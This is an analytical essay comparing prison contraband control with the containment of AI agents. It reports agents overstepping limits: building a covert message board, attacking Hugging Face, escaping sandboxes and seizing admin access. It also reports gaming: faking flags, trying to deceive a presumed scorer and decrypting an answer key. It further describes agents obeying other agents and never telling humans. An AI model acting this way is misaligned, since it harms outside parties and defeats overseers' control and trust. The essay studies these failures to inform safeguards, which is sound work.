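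Sykes also listed what prison takes away: liberty, goods and services, sexual relationships, autonomy and personal safety. Much contraband makes up for one of these losses. A phone restores contact with a partner, and a weapon may make its owner feel safer.

Treloar, McCredie and Lloyd (2016) describe a similar bargain from the prisoner's side in *The Prison Economy of Needles and Syringes*. They interviewed 30 prisoners in New South Wales who had injected drugs. One man said he stayed on good terms with officers because he needed to move between wings before lock-up to fetch drugs and syringes. He called this his "end of the bargain".

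In *Asylums* (1961), written after a year's fieldwork in a psychiatric hospital in Washington, Erving Goffman used the term "make-do" for an available object that people put to a use the institution had not intended, as when patients dried their washing on radiators. Some such practices fit into the institution's routine and others disrupt it. At Rikers Island, prisoners used material from radiator pipes to make weapons. A strict ban on unauthorised uses forbids both, while a guard who bargains can overlook the washing and save his authority for stopping weapons.

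The criminologists Kalinich and Stojkovic argued in 1985 that contraband can stabilise a prison. A prisoner who controls the supply has power that other prisoners accept, and he has a reason to keep the prison quiet, because disorder brings searches and lockdowns that interrupt his trade. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek made the related argument that when California's prisons were small, prisoners knew each other's reputations and could avoid people who didn't pay. As the population grew, this stopped working, and gangs took over enforcing debts and settling disputes.

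This kind of order can be brutal for anyone who owes money. It may also look better in the records than it is, because people who fear a gang don't report assaults. But if these accounts are right, a sudden crackdown could make a prison more violent, at least for a while. Sykes blamed riots at Trenton in 1952 partly on officials' attempts to take back control, which weakened the prisoners who had kept others in line. After the recent security programme, some British staff reported more fights over the drugs that remained. Neither case is strong evidence, since Sykes studied one prison and the British staff were describing their impressions.

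### When control provokes

In *Situational Prison Control* (2002), the criminologist Richard Wortley distinguished between reducing opportunities for misconduct, such as by locking a tool cupboard, and reducing the provocations that lead to it, such as through shorter queues, less noise and politer officers. He warned that the two aims can conflict, because tighter control can cause the frustration and resentment that lead to misconduct. For example, strip searches are meant to remove opportunities, but the man in Western Australia refused his third of the day, and eight officers restrained him.

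Supermax prisons control prisoners about as tightly as possible, usually by holding them alone in their cells for most of the day. Supporters expected that removing the most violent men would make a state's other prisons safer. Briggs, Sundt and Castellano tested this in 2003 by tracking assault figures before and after supermaxes opened in Arizona, Illinois and Minnesota. They found no reduction in violence between prisoners in any of the three states. Assaults on staff fell in Illinois and did not change in Minnesota, while injuries to staff rose temporarily in Arizona.

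The study is a poor test of Wortley's warning, because statewide totals can't show whether supermaxes provoked anyone. A modest benefit could also be hard to see. If the men sent to a supermax had committed 5 percent of the state's assaults, removing them would cut the total by only 5 percent, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide. The results do count against the larger claim that isolating the worst prisoners calms everyone else.

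### Treatment and outside work

If demand matters, prisons that reduce it should have less contraband. Peterson and colleagues found fewer drugs, weapons and phones in prisons that offered treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and fewer weapons in those that offered work outside the prison. They drew on three theories of prison misconduct, which attribute it to harsh conditions, to what prisoners were like before they arrived, and to how managers run the prison. The treatment result could fit any of the three. Treatment may ease a craving, prisoners who accept it may already be less inclined to break rules, or well-run prisons may offer more programmes.

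A related model by Peterson and colleagues gives some idea of the sizes involved. It has no measure of drug treatment but includes work release, in which prisoners leave during the day for a job.

| Finds, as a multiple of those in similar prisons without the feature | Weapons | Drugs | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work release available | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximum security | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Men's prison | 3.1 | 1.5 | 9.1 |

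Prisons with work release had about 62 percent fewer weapon finds (margin of error roughly 17 to 82 percent). The model shows no clear difference for drugs or phones.

The weapons figure may reflect which prisoners get work release more than the effect of the jobs. Prisons give work release to people they trust to come back, many of them near the end of their sentences. The model only separates maximum-security prisons from all the others, so it treats a minimum-security prison with work release as comparable to a medium-security prison without it. The difference between such prisons probably accounts for some of the 62 percent. Officers may also search trusted prisoners less.

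The same caution applies to the finding that prisons with more women on the staff had less contraband of all three kinds. Women's prisons probably employ more women, and they have far fewer phones, so hiring more women wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of phones in a prison.

Outside work may also give prisoners a reason to avoid contraband while making it easier to smuggle in. A man with a job and a release date has a lot to lose by carrying a blade, but he also passes through the gate every day. Prisoners told Treloar and colleagues that people working outside picked up packages left for them. More smuggling could therefore cancel out any fall in demand for drugs. That would fit the table, but so would no effect at all. A prison with more applicants than treatment or work places could test this by filling the places by lottery and comparing the applicants who got one with those who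 didn't.

### The price of a syringe

Drug users in New South Wales can get sterile syringes free outside prison. Inside prison, a sterile syringe typically cost A$100 to A$150, according to interviews by Treloar and colleagues in 2013 and 2014, with reported prices from A$50 to A$350. Even a used one cost A$40. A dose of heroin outside prison cost about A$50.

Prices were lower in low-security prisons, where syringes were easier to get. One man said another prisoner stole nearly two syringes a day for him from the clinic during a mass vaccination campaign. He thought his wing had 20 to 25 syringes at one point, and he sold them for about A$60. This is one man's memory, and prices varied between prisons, but both accounts fit the usual rule that scarcity raises prices.

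Scarcity can also make smuggling more profitable. Suppose sellers in a prison have 20 syringes priced at A$60 each, or A$1,200 in total. If officers seize ten and the price rises to A$150, the sellers can earn A$1,500 from the remaining ten, provided buyers will pay that much.

Syringes pose a further problem because prisoners can share them. Interviewees knew of some that had been in circulation for two or three years, and about one in three prisoners had hepatitis C. One owner rented out his syringe for half a packet of tobacco each time and made perhaps A$100 a week. Whether another prisoner returned a borrowed syringe depended on the owner's size, because borrowers who kept one could expect a beating. Seizing some syringes may mean that more prisoners share each of the rest.

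A prison can remove the price of syringes by supplying sterile ones itself. Treloar and colleagues cite evaluations that found prisons became safer when they did this, with no increase in drug use, but only about 60 of the world's more than 10,000 prisons had such a programme. They also warn that a programme's rules could create new markets. For example, if prisoners had to return an old syringe to get a new one, old syringes would become valuable. Prisons can't supply blades in the same way, but they could apply the idea to phones by making official calls cheaper.

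### The message board at OpenAI

An agent's motive can mean the goal its reasoning and actions point towards, whether or not it wants anything as a prisoner does. The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other.

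METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, a make-do in Goffman's sense, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

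OpenAI had already wiped an earlier message board. In early July, heavy use by agents brought down the software service, and the security team deleted the messages when it rebuilt the service. The people leading the response did not yet understand that agents had been using it to communicate. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had done this before. Unlike a smuggler who changes routes, these agents had no memory of the earlier channel. They found a channel again because their situation still gave them a reason to look for one.

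That reason was usually a task the agents could not do. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for help in its first message. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

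The impossibility of the task may not explain all of that gap, because a hard task also keeps an agent working longer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join the board.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they believed was there, and hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how it worked.

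METR had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several stated reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
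| Reset the practice program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and METR worried that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about. The table is good evidence that the scorer mattered a great deal, but the exact numbers are less reliable.

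In the inspection game described earlier, a person who expects a search is less likely to carry contraband. Here, the agents believed there was an inspection, and that led them to do something much worse than submit a false answer. They reacted differently because their task was impossible and they had no honest way to pass, whereas a prisoner can avoid punishment by carrying nothing. Wortley's warning seems to apply even without frustration or resentment, since a strict check can make evasion more elaborate when compliance brings no reward.

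### Cooperation without payment

Some agents helped the others learn how the scorer worked by running experiments that could end their own run or make their task unwinnable. Many already thought they would fail, so they had less to lose. But METR saw few explicit trades and no sign of agents taking from the board while leaving the shared work to others.

In Skarbek's account, prisoners need gangs partly because someone who lends an item, such as a syringe, may not get it back. An agent loses little by posting a credential, because it keeps its own copy, so agents could share on the board without anyone to enforce debts. Easy sharing also let discoveries spread fast. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack soon joined in.

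OpenAI believes the habit of cooperating came from training in which agents work in teams through an official tool. It found rare cases during training in which agents without the tool improvised a channel. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

Agents also influenced each other's judgment. One had stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, but the break-in continued.

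No agent told a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw nobody to report to. One wrote, "We can notify? No user."

### Finishing the job and passing the test

Anthropic saw Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Their motive seems to have been different from that of most of OpenAI's agents, which were trying to make it look as if they had done what they were asked. Anthropic describes the escapes in a single sentence and gives no figures, so it's unclear how often they happen. It also mentions a model that worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key, which is much closer to how OpenAI's agents behaved.

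Other agents may not have realised that they had crossed a boundary. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI incident with cases at Anthropic and Google. In three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, the instructions described the test as an offline simulation, but an outside partner had left the internet connected. Some Claude models broke into real systems while pursuing the simulated task. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations during tests in May, and Google said the model then stopped each time. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

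A model that mistakes a real company for a practice target needs a clearer boundary and a network that is actually closed. An over-eager model needs to be told which methods its user would accept. These changes would do little to stop an agent that knows it is out of bounds and has no other way to succeed.

### Giving agents less reason to cheat

Developers could start by setting tasks that agents can complete. The figure of 93 percent suggests that removing the 198 unsolved tasks would have prevented most of the activity on the board, although it's a correlation, like the finding on drug treatment in prisons. OpenAI could test it by running the same agents with and without those tasks. But developers use unsolved tasks to discover when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. And in ordinary work, people may not know beforehand that a job is impossible. The agent repairing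 an online shop's delivery fees might find that the fault is in the courier company's system, which it has no permission to change.

Broken tasks may do more damage in training than in tests, because training rewards whatever works. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed beyond their permitted environment during one training run, particularly when the expected tools were missing or faulty. It had told one agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator access to the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Repairing such tasks gives agents fewer chances to learn to cross boundaries, but OpenAI says it can't catch every fault at the scale of its training.

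Explaining the scoring more clearly would have protected Hugging Face but probably spoiled the test. OpenAI had already told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that other methods would fail. If it had also told them that nothing checked their method, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but many would probably have submitted the flag they had worked out by cheating.

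An agent also needs a better option than cheating when it is stuck. Raftari proposes allowing it to stop and report that it is blocked or ask for help. This is more likely to work if training rewards it. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and cheating on an impossible task succeeds 10 percent of the time. An honest attempt scores 0, so cheating does better on average. If correctly reporting that a task is impossible scores 0.3, an agent that is 90 percent sure would average 0.27 by reporting, compared with 0.1 by cheating.

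The agent should get credit for reporting that a task is impossible only if the report is right. Suppose the agent thinks another task has a 20 percent chance of being impossible, and that it has a 15 percent chance of solving it honestly. A report is then worth only 0.06 on average, so the agent does better to continue. If every report scored 0.3, right or wrong, it would do better to give up. The developer therefore needs some tasks that are known to be impossible, and can easily create them by breaking a few tasks on purpose.

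Raftari presents the permitted stop as a hypothesis and outlines an experiment to test it. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but it has not reported results. METR found that hardly any agents thought of telling a human, so giving agents a way to report may not be enough unless training also teaches them to use it.

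The strongest evidence is for improving the model's instructions and surrounding software. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. Unlike the evidence on impossible tasks, this test includes a direct comparison, but it doesn't separate the effects of the instructions and the software.

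Even a hundredfold reduction may be too little when many agents run at once. If 1 percent of 20,000 agents would attack an outside system, the reduction cuts the number of attackers from 200 to two on average. If the agents act independently, there is still an 86 percent chance that at least one will attack. If they share a message board, one agent that finds a way in can tell all the others.

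## Where the comparison with prisons breaks down

A prisoner who finds a way past a control has to explain it to other prisoners, some of whom will get it wrong, whereas an AI agent can post a working method that every other agent can use unchanged. This makes agents harder to contain than prisoners, but several other differences make the developer's job easier than a prison governor's.

### Records, rebuilding and repairs

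Prison officers see only a small part of what prisoners do and have to work out the rest from the contraband they find, informants and injuries. A sandbox can log every command an agent runs and every message it sends. A developer can also rerun an agent in the same situation, which prison staff can't do with an escape. The result may differ because a model can respond differently to the same input, but 25 reruns give a rough idea of how often something happens.

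Complete records help only if someone reviews all of them. After some Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents, according to Raftari. The review had left out some sessions, including one with a fourth incident from January, which the company disclosed in September. Raftari concludes that a clean review means little unless the organisation can show that its records were complete. Someone must also act on what the records show. OpenAI's monitoring picked up agents probing its network two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody stopped the tests.

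Some harmful actions look legitimate in the log. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions cause an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, even though this slows the agent down. Isolation can also hide an agent from monitoring software, as Claude Cowork's virtual machine did.

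Prisons also have to keep using the same buildings. Rikers Island can't replace its old radiator pipes every night, but a developer can delete a sandbox after each task and build a new one from a clean copy. This removes anything the agent left behind and makes containment easier, provided that the deletion is complete. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers staged on two commercial agent products in 2025. In one product, data survived from one temporary container to the next, so one user might have seen what another had left. Rebuilding also restores whatever flaw the agent used. After OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board along with the service it ran on, other agents soon built a new one.

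Developers can also test a sandbox until it fails. A prison governor can't start a riot to see whether the doors hold, and New York's investigators had to carry real blades and heroin into working jails. Attacking a copy of a sandbox endangers no one, as long as the copy is sealed. In one of the Anthropic tests that had internet access by mistake, an agent that had been told it was in a simulation published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Raftari recommends checking the boundary before each test and while the agent is running.

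Repairs spread faster in software too. A company that runs agents on its own servers can repair all of them at once. When users run an agent on their own computers, a repair protects them only once they install it. OpenClaw, one such agent, came out in November 2025 and within months had more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 46 of them critical or high-severity, according to Pirch and colleagues. A flaw in one copy of a program is also in every other copy, whereas a loose vent at one prison is little evidence of loose vents at another.

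### Many fast copies

Speed makes containment harder. If 50 agents each run 30 commands a minute, a person who takes ten seconds to read each command can check only six of the 1,500, or 0.4 percent. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that they watch for signs that the agent has gone off course instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts that this approach will work well when one person supervises several agents, or as agents write more complicated commands.

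The number of agents matters more when they can communicate. Suppose 100 agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of discovering a way out. If they can't communicate, one gets out on average. If they can, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one finds the way and all 100 can use it, so the average rises to 63. Prisoners share methods too, especially when they transfer between prisons, but a prisoner who learns a method still needs the materials, skill and nerve to use it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, passed each other working credentials and programs on their message board.

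The 100 agents may also be copies of one model, with the same weaknesses. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, 24 of 25 runs ended in the same leak. Among 25 prisoners, some would be suspicious, lazy or bad at following instructions. Uniformity helps with testing, because a developer who studies one copy learns about all of them, but it removes the protection that differences between people provide.

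### Abilities that keep growing

The two-box limit dates from the mid-1990s and still works on prisoners much like those of that time. They have better tools now, especially drones, but are probably no more inventive. AI models, however, are improving quickly enough for a control to become outdated within a year.

METR measures this growth by time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that doubling rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a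 developer who tests a sandbox every January would be relying by December on a result from much weaker agents.

The trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the 10 percent margin also applies to the figure of 3.6 months, horizons grow eightfold to thirteenfold a year. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

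A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's. This is a good reason not to expect agents to replace a research team next year.

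An agent's unreliability is less reassuring about containment, because the agent only has to escape once. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would be a poor employee, but if it can make 20 independent escape attempts with no penalty for failure, it has an 88 percent chance of getting out at least once.

Tests of hacking ability show a similarly steep rise. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute, part of the British government, then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

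| Model | Completed runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

"We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive wrote.

The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect how the public versions behave, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes out of 12 may therefore overstate how well GPT-6.2 Astra would do against a correctly configured network with people defending it.

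The institute had also asked the models to break into a network, to measure whether they could. An agent repairing an online shop's delivery fees has no such instruction. But the test does show that a well-designed network may delay an agent only briefly when nobody is watching it. Something similar happened at Clinton prison, where the walls were sound but nobody noticed an empty bed for 85 nights.

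### Access that keeps widening

Prisons exist mainly to confine people, so a governor who prevents escapes has done the most basic part of the job, even though prisons also have to educate prisoners, employ them and prepare them for release. Companies deploy AI agents to get work done, and an agent that never leaves its sandbox may do nothing useful. Each time an agent succeeds, the company has a reason to give it more access.

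Anthropic says that twelve months earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. That level of access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has reduced the likelihood, while wider access has increased the possible damage. Suppose training halves the chance of a serious failure from two in 1,000 tasks to one, while wider access raises the damage from £10,000 to £50,000. The average loss per task then rises from £20 to £50.

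Prisoners also gain access as they move to open prisons or get jobs outside. But an AI company can lose business to a rival that gives its agents more freedom, and prison services face no such competition. A company can still hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it thought the possible damage was too great. Anthropic also expects to release models of similar ability more widely as defenders strengthen important systems.

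Some agents can extend their own access. OpenClaw can change its own code or install new skills, which are instructions and programs written by other people. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 a security service documented hundreds of malicious ones. Prisons have nothing like this. The equivalent would be letting prisoners add items to the prison shop's approved list themselves, when some of the suppliers were hostile.

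This makes containment harder, because a sandbox that suits an agent today may be too restrictive for the work its owner wants next month. The developer then has to decide again what the agent may access, usually while someone waits.

### Punishment, release dates and motives

A prisoner who breaks the rules can lose his games console, his job or his place in a less restrictive unit, and he may spend longer inside. These threats work because he will still be around to suffer the loss. A man with two months left to serve has a strong reason not to use a contraband phone.

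An agent's run ends when it finishes the task or reaches its step limit, whether it has behaved well or badly. The developer can stop it early or retrain the model, but retraining changes how future copies tend to behave and doesn't threaten the copy that broke the rule. Expected consequences can still affect an agent's choices, though when OpenAI's agents imagined a scorer, it led them to do something worse than cheat. Controls on agents therefore have to rely much more on making an action impossible than on deterring it.

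A good record is also a weaker reason to trust an AI agent than to trust a prisoner. Hall's proposal for Separation Centres would let prisoners earn access to a kitchen, which makes some sense because the man who earns the access is the one who uses it. When a company replaces a model, the new one has no record of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but its successors did in every completed run, so a network owner who had become less careful after testing Sol would have been badly misled.

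Motives also differ, though less than the comparison with criminals suggests. Raftari argues that an agent needs no hostile aim to do serious harm, only persistence in pursuing a narrow goal. Anthropic found that the models that reached real systems during its tests were willing to do harm for a narrow goal. They also reasoned towards the conclusion that suited the task, for instance by treating signs that a target was real as part of the exercise. But many prisoners aren't hostile to the prison either. A man who hides a phone to talk to his children is also pursuing a narrow goal, and some prisoners make weapons out of fear.

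An overzealous agent with no wish to escape may stop at a clear boundary, which makes containment easier, though by Google's account Gemini stopped only once it was inside real systems. Overzealousness also makes containment harder, because the warning signs are less visible. A prison officer can watch for anger, debts or a feud, but to a developer, an overzealous agent's breach can look like diligent work until the last step.

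These cases can't show what motives later agents will have. Several of the best-documented ones come from hacking tests in which companies deliberately removed safeguards.

### Searches that courts allow

Prison searches have legal limits, although American courts set them loosely. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a federal jail in New York could inspect prisoners' body cavities after every contact visit, without suspecting anyone in particular. Staff had caught only one prisoner trying to smuggle something in this way, which the majority thought might be because the searches deterred others. Nobody had tested that by searching less, as several Australian prisons later did.

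In *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), a prisoner in Virginia complained that an officer had searched his cell purely to harass him and had destroyed some of his belongings. The US Supreme Court held, by five to four, that prisoners have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their cells, so the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches doesn't protect them there. They may still have a remedy for lost property, or for harassment severe enough to count as cruel punishment.

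In *Van der Ven v. the Netherlands* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a maximum-security unit's weekly strip searches of a prisoner, together with its other strict measures, amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. Officers had searched him every week for about three and a half years, apparently without ever finding anything. By that standard, Western Australia would have had difficulty justifying its searches of 32 prisoners, each of whom officers searched more than 200 times in a year.

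No court protects an agent's workspace from search. A developer can read every file, copy the agent and examine it without giving a reason, which makes containment much easier. But privacy law protects the people whose data an agent handles. A complete record of an agent that answers customers' emails includes those emails, so the law may limit what a company can store and who can read it.

### Whether agents have interests

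People disagree about whether AI agents could have a claim to protection. In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". The ban covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempts frustration, dark fiction, and testing and research. Claude can enforce it by ending a conversation, which some versions have been able to do since August 2025.

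The policy places no limit on sandboxes, monitoring or hostile tests. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Goa notes that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20 percent. This estimate is weak evidence, because the model learned from human writing how to talk about consciousness.

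Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he also called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. This concern could apply even if models feel nothing, since training could teach a model to value itself and therefore resist shutdown. A model might also be able to suffer even if telling it so were unwise. Researchers could test Suleyman's prediction by training similar models with and without material saying that their welfare matters, then comparing how they respond to being stopped.

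In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on humans or animals. Safety researchers confine AI systems, watch them constantly, deceive them in tests, alter them and shut them down. Long, Sebo and Sims find a "moderately strong" tension between safety and welfare, taking into account how uncertain it is that AI systems have interests at all, but they don't conclude that safety should give way. They want researchers to look for measures that serve both aims and to work out in advance how to handle the conflicts that remain.

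If agents do have interests, containment becomes harder to justify and perhaps more expensive. Planting a fake credential to see whether an agent takes it would be deception and would need a reason, as a strip search does in Europe. Other measures might still be easy to justify. Letting an agent stop and report that a task is impossible reduces its incentive to cheat, and would also help the agent if being stuck is bad for it.

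### What computer security already offers

A security engineer could accept the evidence about razors and strip searches and still see no use for it, because computer scientists have studied confinement for more than 50 years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on, and pointed out that even the bill for its services could carry a hidden message. Something similar went wrong at Claude Cowork's approved address. Two years after Lampson's paper, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access its job requires.

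Pirch and colleagues apply these ideas to agents by treating the language model as an untrusted user of an operating system, the runtime as the kernel (the core program that controls access to everything else) and the tools as the requests a user may make of the kernel. They examined OpenClaw and three similar agents this way. All four mixed trusted instructions and strangers' text in the same model input. They also enforced their limits on files at the same level of privilege as the part that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that part could get past the limits. Both flaws break established rules of operating system design, and many such flaws have well-known repairs that the comparison with prisons would not have suggested.

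Employees and contractors are a closer comparison for AI agents than prisoners are. Companies already manage the danger from these people, who have legitimate access, as insider risk. They are there to work, gain access as they prove useful, and mostly mean no harm, but an outsider can trick them. Eykholt and colleagues describe an agent as a "controllable insider threat". Comparing agents with prisoners assumes a hostility that many incidents don't support. Much of the prison evidence also comes from comparisons without a control group.

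Prisons add to the evidence from computer security because they have experience with people who live inside the boundary, depend on the prison for supplies, and face the same staff every day. They also have evidence about those staff. This is a better reason for the comparison than the usual one, that prisons offer decades of field evidence about people who adapt to each new control. Computer security has decades of evidence about adaptive attackers too, much of it better recorded.

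The IBM tests suggest why that evidence might matter. Both products had been through formal review, and the principle of least privilege was 50 years old. Yet in one product, the agent's container could reach stored copies of code from other projects. Its developers told the testers that a user who assigned the agent a task was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". These engineers presumably knew the principle and had reasons for not applying it. Prison research is more useful for understanding such reasons, including why officers wave a colleague past a ringing metal detector and how four exemptions from a property limit became ten.

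The operating system comparison also has limits. An operating system can keep a program's instructions separate from its data, but a language model takes in both as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues accept that some of what agents do is insecure by design. Least privilege also applies whatever an agent's motive, so an engineer who relies on it has no reason to ask why agents keep testing the boundary, and may not notice that many of them have a task they cannot do.
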